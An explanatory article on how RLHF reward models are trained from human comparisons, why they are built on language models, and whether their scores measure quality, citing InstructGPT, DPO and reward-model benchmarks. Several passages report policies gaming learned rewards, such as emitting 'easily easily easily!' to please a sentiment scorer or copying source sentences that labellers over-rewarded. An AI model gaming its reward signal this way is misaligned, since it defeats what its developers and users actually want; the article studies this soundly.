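# Language models as reward models in RLHF, and what a learned reward score means

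## How human comparisons become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. The model is first trained on a huge collection of documents to predict the next word, or piece of a word. This alone does not make it a useful assistant, since the most likely continuation of a question found on the internet may be another question, a joke or a falsehood. In RLHF, developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. The developers then adjust the first model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

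Researchers disagree about how to interpret the reward score, though they are all describing the output of the same procedure. Some treat it as a measurement of how good an answer is, others as a record of what certain people preferred, and others as a training signal that means nothing outside the training run.

### Why people compare answers

For some tasks, a programmer can write the reward down. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a sum has one right result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where this fails. It is not clear how to express either goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation tends to satisfy the formula without cleaning the table.

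Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a view, but there is no correct answer to check it against. Before RLHF, researchers had formulas for scoring some kinds of text. ROUGE, for instance, scores a summary by the word sequences it shares with one that a person wrote. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, and the one with the best ROUGE scores lost to another of their models in 80% of head-to-head judgements by people.

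Developers ask people for examples of good answers, but they also ask them to judge answers, because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce themselves. Having a person judge every answer during training would cost far too much. Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced two million answers in a single training run, against at most 60,000 human labels. Developers therefore use a small number of human judgements to train a reward model, which can then score a very large number of answers.

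Asking labellers (the people who judge answers) to compare answers avoids most of the problems with asking for ratings. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but two careful labellers would often use the scale differently, so that one person's 6 was another's 8. Many ratings could also bunch at 7 and 8, where a careless labeller could guess without being noticed. The ratings drifted during training too, because labellers got used to better answers and graded them more harshly. With comparisons, a strict labeller and a lenient one can still agree that the first answer is better than the second. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A good rating carries more information than a comparison, but in Ziegler and colleagues' tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful.

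In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and asked which looked closer to the desired behaviour. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, asking labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a story. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to make the model write more cheerfully, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

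### The three stages

The best-known early application is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three stages of training.

The first stage of InstructGPT's training was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had also written, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. The second stage produced the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked several answers, and OpenAI trained the reward model to predict the rankings. The third stage was reinforcement learning, which needed no new human labels. The policy answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the policy towards answers that scored well. InstructGPT went through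 this loop 256,000 times, on about 31,000 prompts.

### From a choice to a number

The second stage has to turn "this one is better" into a score. The standard tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a score r and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)), as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does in deriving the training loss, gives the form that developers use:

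P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

In a reward model the scores come from a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training consists of making the network's predictions fit the labellers' choices. For each preference pair the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

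loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gave A a 69% chance of being preferred. The loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37. If the labeller had chosen B, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss would have been about 1.17.

A training step then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. In the example, this raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores moved to 1.25 and 0.35, the predicted probability would rise to 71% and the loss would fall to 0.34. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 0.69 when the labeller chose B. If labellers kept seeing pairs like this one and picked A 69% of the time, the two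 pushes would cancel and the gap between the scores would settle at 0.8. The gap therefore predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other.

Labellers only choose between answers and never enter a score such as 1.2. The reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so a training step that raises answer A's score tends to raise the scores of similar answers too. This is how the model can score text that no labeller has seen.

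Training on real labels requires some adjustments. People sometimes choose the worse option even when the other is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. They first shuffled all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched the training pairs too closely to predict new ones well. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

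### The penalty for drifting

In the third stage the policy is under pressure to find whatever scores well, and the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that labellers saw. Far from those answers its scores are guesses, and some will be much too high. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as:

total reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

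Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability the policy gives the answer, π₀(y|x) the probability the starting model gave it, and β a number the developers choose. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If training has made an answer a hundred times more probable, the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6 and the penalty about 0.09. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so papers call this term the KL penalty.

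Ziegler and colleagues ran an experiment without the penalty. In place of human judgement, they used a program they had trained on Amazon reviews to rate how positive a text was. The policy stopped producing sentences and instead produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the program rated as very positive. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. The penalty limits this problem by keeping the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, but it does not make the scores themselves more accurate.

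### Who judged InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3. But their preferences depended on who they were and what OpenAI had asked of them, and Ouyang and colleagues documented both in unusual detail.

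OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Two of its four screening tests selected people who agreed with OpenAI's own researchers, one on which text was sensitive and the other on how to rank answers. Both had a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. The other two tests covered how well candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7, and which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

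While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Labellers also had to guess what the user had wanted, because they saw only the prompt and had no contact with the person who wrote it.

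The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test and did not use their labels for training. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Carelessness does not seem to explain the disagreement. When two of the 2019 paper's authors each picked the best of four summaries, they chose the same one only 61% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

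Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular labellers by splitting their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. The drop is small, and 69.6% is not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. However, all five groups were hired through the same process and worked under the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the scores would predict anyone else's choices.

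### What "subjective" means

A reward score is subjective because it depends on who judged, what they were asked and how their answers were combined. InstructGPT's labellers illustrate the first two factors, and Ziegler and colleagues' work on summaries shows how much the instructions can matter. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers meant to teach.

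The third part is how answers are combined. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, and the training loss pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores. Ouyang and colleagues noted that for text affecting a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to labellers from that group. Doing so would change the scores even if every labeller's choices stayed the same.

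The score is still not arbitrary, because it predicts the choices of people outside the training data. A programming mistake also showed that the score had captured what labellers were told to penalize, accurately enough to lead a policy to it. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest scores while keeping its writing fluent. They had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

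### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers in 2026 use learned rewards alongside two alternatives, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as a unit test or a known final answer. It is inexpensive and consistent, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that such checks mostly cannot assess open-ended helpfulness. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model usually applies. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with all three: rule-based checks for logic and code, a learned reward model for tasks with no checkable answer, and rubrics for research reports. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained first with verifiable rewards and later with RLHF, to improve instruction following and the overall quality of interaction. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on rule-based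 rewards alone, and it tended to mix languages in its answers. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek used supervised and preference-based training in the final stages of the model's successor to fix this.

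## Why reward models are usually language models

A reward model must handle prompts and answers on any subject and in any wording, so developers rarely build one from scratch. They take a language model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word, and replace its last layer.

### Replacing the last layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,048 numbers. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

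To make a scalar reward model, developers remove this layer and attach a much smaller one, called a head, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y) = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_D h_D

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of answer y to prompt x, u is the vector of weights in the head, and D is the length of both. If D were 3 instead of 2,048, a hidden state of (0.5, −1, 2) and weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) would give a score of 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2.

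The head reads the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only the final hidden state depends on the whole answer. Scores for unfinished text can be erratic. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* reports an experiment that fed a sentence to a public reward model one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, but adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.201. During PPO training, developers often give less weight to answers that were cut off, because their rewards vary so much.

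Training usually adjusts both the new head and the billions of weights inherited from the language model. Ouyang and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the eight open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Researchers can also freeze the inherited weights and train only the head, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) did with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets.

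Training usually lasts one epoch, a single pass over the data. Lambert describes this as the most common practice, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model tended to overfit after one epoch. Each label is only a choice between two answers, and a network with billions of weights can memorise tens of thousands of such choices. Labellers disagree about many of these choices because the answers are close, and on a second pass the model can reduce its loss by memorising which answer was chosen, which does not help it score new answers. In *WorldPM*, however, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used one epoch for their largest training runs but at least two when they fine-tuned on smaller datasets, keeping the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs.

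### What pretraining contributes

Reward models usually start from a language model mainly because the quality of an answer depends on what it means. "The drug did reduce deaths" and "The drug did not reduce deaths" differ by one word, so a word-overlap metric such as ROUGE gives them similar scores. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred summaries produced by optimising a learned reward model to those produced by optimising ROUGE.

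Razin and colleagues worked out how a reward model carries what it learns from one answer over to another. If the inherited weights are frozen, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some new answer by approximately

η · g · h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where η is the size of the step and g is the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one. Pretraining tends to give texts with similar meanings similar hidden states, so a label on one pair also affects answers that make the same point in other words.

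Researchers trained reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using only four handwritten responses of each kind. The models then ranked every pair of paraphrased responses correctly, but agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared chatbot answers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.5% when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, so the scores still depended partly on wording.

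Pretraining also helps explain why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough to train a reward model. The model has already learned English and arithmetic, so it only has to learn from the labels which of the differences it can already detect should count. Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that earlier training can substitute for labels. They gave a 72-billion-parameter language model an extra stage of training on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as the labels. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary preference datasets. With about 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage raised accuracy on a test of computer code from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

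A reward model's performance still depends heavily on which qualities its training comparisons favour. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole network. But when Razin and colleagues trained scalar reward models on correct and incorrect maths solutions, the models reached 97% accuracy on similar problems and 50.5% on general chat and code, no better than guessing. One plausible explanation is that forum voters also favour clear and complete explanations, useful in any subject, while a dataset of right and wrong solutions teaches little besides mathematical correctness. A reward model can also inherit preferences from its base model.

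### New text and shared tools

During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing answers that no labeller has seen, and the reward model has to score them all. A language model can process any text, but this does not make its scores reliable. The scalar models that Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback were right 62.1% of the time on maths and code.

Language models are also convenient to use as reward models. Lambert notes that a standard software library can attach a linear head to a language model, and that the loss takes only a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the data and spreading the training over many machines, which language model developers have to do anyway. This convenience does not show that a model that needs less compute would do worse.

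Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, tested a design that needs less compute. They ran each answer through Gemma 2B once, saved the hidden state as a fixed input (an embedding), and trained a separate network with fewer than 600,000 parameters on these embeddings. Training the network on 10,000 samples and evaluating it took 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 79 minutes on a GPU for a reward model made by fine-tuning Gemma 2B.

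Using a stronger reward model to supply the labels made it possible to vary the error rate from about 5% to 45%. With few labels or very noisy ones, the small network matched or beat the fine-tuned language models. It also matched them throughout on a harmlessness dataset. On a helpfulness dataset, the fine-tuned Gemma 2B did better and gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

These results suggest that much of what a reward model needs is already in the hidden states before preference training begins. Adjusting the inherited weights is still worthwhile when there are enough good labels. The small network also depends on a language model to produce its inputs. Sun and colleagues point out that the model writing the answers already computes these hidden states, so obtaining them can require no extra computation. Reusing them is harder during reinforcement learning, because the policy's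 hidden states shift as its weights change.

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective that RLHF already uses, which is the reward minus the penalty for drifting. For any reward r, there is an exact formula for the policy that does best on this objective:

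π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. DPO puts the remaining term, the implicit reward β log(π/π₀), into the usual loss and trains the policy's probabilities. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made a hundred times more probable has an implicit reward of about 0.46, and one that has become half as probable has about −0.07.

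Razin and colleagues compared the implicit reward with a scalar head, using the same data, the same loss and the same six starting models. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each method ranked the preferred answer higher:

| Test answers | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

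The implicit reward is weaker on the first two tests because it depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes one phrasing more probable can make another phrasing of the same idea less probable. In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing responses, the implicit reward ranked about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a different explanation some researchers had suggested, that the model has to learn both. The test task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce a single one.

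They did not establish why the implicit reward did better on maths and code. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that implicit rewards are generally the weaker kind of reward model, but the last row of the table is a clear exception. Implicit rewards also have a practical drawback, since computing the ratio requires keeping a copy of the starting model.

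### How size and data affect accuracy

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. Liu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They trained language models of several sizes on the same 26 million preference pairs and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks:

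| Base model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

Larger models scored higher within each family, but size was not the only factor. The two 8-billion-parameter models differed by 6.5 points despite having the same training data. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8.

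Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to the quality of their data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. In an early version of the project, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model. Human annotators seem to have been necessary for the checking, since in a smaller test, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3.

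The benefit of scale also depends on what the test measures. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their StackExchange pairs. With more data, all three got better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a known right answer, more data improved the 72-billion-parameter model on every test and the smallest model on none. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size, and the largest model did no better than the middle one.

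Part of the explanation is style. Early in training, the models were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data the models relied less on length, which lowered their scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests. Scale can also help predict people's choices. In Liu and colleagues' results, accuracy on votes by chatbot users rose from 65.3% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 70.6% with the largest. Their training data came from a much wider range of sources than one network of forums.

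Accuracy matters mainly because it should lead to better answers from the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured answer quality directly. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, and checked the picks with the large model. The improvement grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

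The theory behind this formula treats training as a selection problem. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log n), which grows very slowly as n increases. On the fitted curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

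Better-chosen comparisons can partly make up for having fewer of them. In an experiment in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the preferred answer in each pair was the best of several candidates. With 16 candidates, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with two candidates, although generating the answers took twice as much computing. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses information about how strong each preference was, and one version matched the accuracy of standard training with about 30% fewer pairs.

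A reward model can also be larger than the policy it trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports tests with a 4-billion-parameter policy and generative reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest reward model produced the best policy when the reward models gave a verdict directly, but the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion one when they wrote out their reasoning first.

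### Models trained to predict correctness

Some models with almost the same architecture learn from a different kind of label. An outcome reward model estimates whether an answer to a problem is correct. Its training data consists of single answers marked right or wrong, with no need for pairs, and its loss is

loss = −[ c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p) ]

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the probability of correctness that the model predicts. In the version that Lambert describes, the head makes a prediction at every token of the answer, and each prediction has the same target, which is whether the final result was right. An answer that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning therefore counts as fully correct.

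A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Annotators typically mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. This can catch errors that a correct final answer would hide, but the labels are expensive. A cheaper method is to have a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Zhong and colleagues report that models trained on labels produced this way are worse at finding incorrect steps than language models acting as judges. They also note that correctness is often hard to define for an intermediate step.

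If an outcome reward model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct, whatever the prompt. A preference score of 0.8 means nothing by itself, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The training method determines which kind of score a model produces, even in mathematics. Lambert points out that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions is still a preference model, although people often call it an outcome reward model.

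## The view that the score measures quality

On the most ambitious reading, a reward score measures how good an answer is. Some answers really are better than others, for example because they are correct or address what the user wanted. Labellers notice these differences imperfectly, but a model fitted to enough of their choices recovers the underlying quality.

### Labels as noisy readings

The Bradley-Terry model fits this view well. Suppose answers A and B have true qualities q(A) and q(B). A labeller perceives each quality with some error and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the chance of picking A is exactly σ(q(A) − q(B)), the formula that developers use to train reward models. The fitted score r is then an estimate of q, up to an added constant.

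Noise of this kind averages out. With a quality gap of 0.8, a single labeller picks the better answer 69% of the time, a majority of 11 independent labellers picks it 91% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it more than 99.99% of the time. Developers rarely collect that many labels for one pair, but a reward model scores every answer with the same weights, so labelling errors on thousands of similar pairs can cancel similarly.

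Chess ratings work on this principle. A strong player sometimes loses to a weak one, so a single game is weak evidence of who is better, but ratings fitted to many games predict later results. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, ranks chatbots with the same statistical model.

The analogy is incomplete. A chess rating estimates the ability to win games, which is what playing strength means. But a reward score estimates how likely labellers are to prefer an answer to others, so it measures quality only if they tend to prefer better answers. Averaging labels doesn't ensure this, because it removes only the errors that labellers don't share. If length impresses most labellers, collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that effect more precise.

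Some evidence suggests that labels reflect more than taste. For their Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check preference data in three ways and trained a reward model on each result. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt required, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and have a language model run code. A search engine helps annotators find out whether an answer is true far more than it helps them report a taste. Liu and colleagues also took pairs their filters had thrown out, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and put them back into the training data. Scores improved at every stage, as one would expect if many of the original labels were mistakes.

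### Three benchmarks

The premise that better answers win comparisons is easiest to test when someone can tell which answer is right without asking for a preference. Three widely used benchmarks include such tests.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The overall result is the unweighted average across six domains: factuality, maths, safety, precise instruction following (such as answering without the letter u), focus (staying on topic) and ties.

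The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This domain comes closer than the others to testing what people expect of a measuring instrument, because equally good answers should get similar scores. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama scored 81.2 on ties, but the smallest model in the series scored 34.0.

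*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can detect errors when the writing style is misleading. It pairs right and wrong answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and each appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and bold type. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In three, the styles match (Normal); in three, the right answer has the richer style (Easy); and in three, the wrong answer does (Hard). In the Hard comparisons, a bias toward richer style favors the wrong answer, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains.

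One reward model gave 4.48 to a short answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

The third benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has a correctness part and a preference part. For the correctness part, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with a single chatbot and checked every answer mechanically, for instance by running code. They dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. The preference part contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people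 cast on Chatbot Arena. A baseline named for its preference for verbosity scored 46% on correctness, slightly worse than guessing, so favouring longer answers is not enough to score well on that part.

Skywork's models show how quickly scores have risen. All three models in this table have 8 billion parameters and are built on Llama 3.1. The experimental version also trained on the swapped pairs.

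| Test | Skywork-Reward (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Experimental V2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| RM-Bench, average | 64.7 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 49.3 | 86.5 | 93.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |

Guessing would give 50% on every test except RewardBench 2. The 2024 model did no better than guessing on the Hard comparisons, while the 2025 models mostly chose the right answer even when the wrong one looked more impressive. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 reward models in September 2026, and another Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Qwen3, had the highest average.

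Results on RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE call for caution, partly because both reuse prompts from well-known public tests that may also be in training data. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Malik and colleagues used mostly new prompts, partly to avoid it. Skywork's lead is smaller on their benchmark, although its questions are also harder.

### What forum votes can teach

Many preference datasets contain labels that reflect correctness, so models trained on them can unsurprisingly recognise correct answers. The WorldPM study by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team is a stronger test because its training labels came only from StackExchange votes. Each label pooled readers' votes on two replies and did not indicate which was correct.

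Even so, training on more votes made the 72-billion-parameter model better on every test with known right answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding set and on instruction following, but got worse on another coding set and on graduate-level science questions. The largest model's gains may be the best evidence for the quality view. Forum votes carry information about correctness, and a large enough model can learn it and apply it to questions from outside the forums.

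More votes did not help on the subjective tests, which used Chatbot Arena votes, ratings by trained annotators and labels by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum's voters judged by different standards from those behind the test labels. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the results considerably for the Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels but hardly at all for the trained annotators, who had worked from guidelines and under quality control. Even after the adjustment, more votes did not help, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

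They also had the 72-billion-parameter model pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, and graded its picks on two other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, which instructs an AI judge to value concise answers, the picks kept improving until the model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge picks the best answer from a human point of view and tends to favour long ones, the picks were best at 0.6 million pairs. A defender of the quality view can argue that AlpacaEval's judge is biased towards length and that the model was improving throughout. That may be right, but it assumes that concise answers are better, which neither the votes nor the test results establish.

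### Where the "correct" label comes from

Benchmark scores are all reported as accuracy, but the answer marked as correct comes from very different sources.

| Source of the label | Where it is used | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check, known answer or answer checked by hand | PPE correctness; RM-Bench maths and code; RewardBench 2 maths, ties and instruction following | The score tracks correctness on that kind of task |
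| Errors or off-topic answers made on purpose | RM-Bench chat; RewardBench 2 focus | The score falls when an answer has that kind of fault |
| Two language models that agree | RewardBench 2 factuality | The score matches those models' judgement of the facts |
| Rules on what a chatbot should refuse | Safety parts of RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | The score matches those rules |
| One user's vote | PPE human preference | The score predicts Chatbot Arena users' choices |

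Only the first two rows directly support the quality view, and they do so for particular tasks. A reward model that ranks working code above broken code has learned something about code that is true regardless of who labelled the data. This does not make it a good judge of advice or poetry, just as Razin and colleagues' maths-trained models were no use on general chat.

Asking people to rate an answer's correctness is a poor substitute for checking it. Wang, He and colleagues examined a dataset in which several people had rated the same answers from 0 to 4. The correctness ratings differed by at least two points on 42% of answers, almost as often as the helpfulness ratings, at 43%. About 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for correctness. Some of this spread is chance, because each answer has only a few ratings, but it is much more than one would expect if each rating measured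 correctness with a small error.

High accuracy on votes supports the quality view much less. An accuracy of 77.3% on the preference part of PPE means that the model predicted about three quarters of Arena users' choices. It could do this because the reward score measures quality and users can recognise it, or because the model learned what this group of users tends to like, in which case another group might like something else. *UXBench Pro* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 do not test whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users.

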